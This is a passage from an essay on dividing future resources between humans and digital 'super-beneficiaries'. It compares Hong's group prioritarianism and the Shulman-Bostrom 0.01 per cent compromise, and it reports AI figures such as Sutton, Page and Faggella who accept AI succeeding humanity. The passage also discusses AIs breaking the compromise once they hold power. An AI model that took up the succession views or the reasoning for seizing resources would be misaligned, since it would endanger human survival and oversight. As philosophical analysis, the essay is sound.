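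As of late 2026, philosophers do not seem to have published a detailed reply to Hong. The closest rival is Hendrycks's theory, which weights each being's well-being by its connection to an existing person or community. Both theories make additional minds of a familiar kind count for less, but Hong's gives strong priority to a small, isolated group that already exists, while Hendrycks's gives that group very little weight until its members build relationships and a shared history with the community. Hendrycks would also restrict the autonomy of AIs until they have done so.

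Social ties are an uncertain defence for humans. Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds could work as our advisers, administrators and personal assistants. We might then have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

### Reserving a ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom reach a division like Hong's without a new theory of value. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. The next table scores these policies with Hong's numbers, in a world that could support a million humans at 100 or ten million super-beneficiaries at 10,000. Each score is a percentage of the best of the three.

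| Policy | Total utilitarianism | Square-root prioritarianism | Group Prioritarianism, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.1% | 1% | incomparable |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |

A utilitarian and a prioritarian lose almost nothing by accepting the compromise, because it gives up only one super-beneficiary in 10,000. If the super-beneficiaries already exist and only have to give up some resources, a square-root prioritarian loses even less. Cutting each one's well-being by 0.01 per cent reduces the moral value of that well-being by 0.005 per cent, and humans gain something in return. The logarithmic version of Group Prioritarianism, by contrast, ranks the compromise about as low as an even split in a world with a fiftieth of the resources.

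Humans would also do well, if Shulman and Bostrom are right that 0.01 per cent of a vastly richer world gives them more than 90 per cent of what they would want from having everything. If the alternative to a compromise is a struggle that one side wins completely, then on these figures humans should prefer the compromise unless their chance of winning is above 90 per cent, and utilitarians who side with the super-beneficiaries should prefer it unless their chance is above 99.99 per cent.

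Hong finds it striking that the square root gives humans exactly the 0.01 per cent share that Shulman and Bostrom propose when super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient. But the match depends on that number. This division is also the best one according to Hong's theory, whereas Shulman and Bostrom recommend it, without claiming that it is the best outcome, as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect the variety of moral views, and a sensible bargain between parties who could otherwise fight.

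Each of these grounds has limits. Shulman and Bostrom say that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would have us give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if we think this is unlikely to be right, because the stakes are so high if it is. They find it more plausible that we should reserve some resources for existing humans. Bargaining protects humans only while they have something to bargain with, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that letting power determine each side's share comes "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right.

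Keeping the agreement is the harder problem. Once super-beneficiaries exist and control most resources, a utilitarian would gain by taking the last 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They compare this to how societies protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is wrong to design minds to consent, since many people would object to parents who engineered their children's preferences. They answer that a programmer, unlike a parent, may have no natural default to fall back on, and that a digital mind need not have hidden desires that conflict with its designed ones.

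In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares, and say that the case for each is weaker than for the one before. First, everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. Second, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people comes to 0.0008 per cent. Third, existing humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. This is a thousand times the share in the original compromise, and a total utilitarian would count it as a loss of about a tenth of the possible value. But Bostrom and Shulman add that total utilitarians don't care where or when well-being occurs, so most of the super-beneficiaries' share could lie in distant galaxies in the far future.

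AI Frontiers objects that under the compromise "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium". As a complaint about living standards, this is weak, because a ten-thousandth of the accessible universe is far more than humans have now. The commentary's better objection is that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the compromise. If the choice were between a safe future for humans and a risky one with far more well-being, a utilitarian might still take the risk.

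### Those who accept replacement

Some people in the AI industry would not insist on any share for humans. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". AI Frontiers reports that when someone asked him about human extinction, he said "I think it would be OK" if we were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

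Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view. According to Jacobin, he has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Its organizer, Dan Faggella, asked the audience whether to tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and suggested that AI might carry the flame much further and experience bliss that we cannot imagine. An unnamed researcher from a major AI company said he would accept a future in which no humans survive, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them.

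Faggella's argument is close to the utilitarian case for super-beneficiaries, but others who accept replacement don't appeal to well-being. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He writes that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". AI Frontiers describes accelerationists as valuing intelligence, complexity and the use of energy. No way of weighting well-being could therefore change their conclusion.

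Total utilitarians can argue for replacement more directly. When Zeren asked online how total utilitarians could argue against human extinction, one commenter replied that digital minds might have no experiences, and that it would be naive to act on a conclusion most moral theories reject. But the commenter added that a totalist probably has "to accept something like this argument in the limit".

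### What each side must concede

People who favour complete replacement because it increases well-being must concede that almost all of the gain is available without it. They and supporters of the compromise disagree only about the last ten-thousandth of resources. To insist on taking that too, they would need to be nearly certain that digital minds have well-being, that total utilitarianism or something close to it is true, and that trying to take everything wouldn't provoke a conflict they could lose. Sutton's claim that succession is coming doesn't support their case, because an inevitable outcome can still be bad.

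Shulman and Bostrom's compromise could be unstable. It appeals to both sides while neither knows who will win, but the super-beneficiaries have less reason to keep it once they have the power to break it.

Reserving even a small percentage of resources for humans could mean forgoing a very large amount of well-being. If the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives, as Bostrom once estimated, a ten-thousandth of its resources could support 10⁴⁸ of them. Anyone who would reserve those resources for humans has to justify that loss. Hong answers that well-being matters more in a group that has less of it, which commits him to giving insects a share on the same terms. Those who reject his answer can appeal to moral uncertainty, loyalty, or something valuable about humanity besides its well-being.
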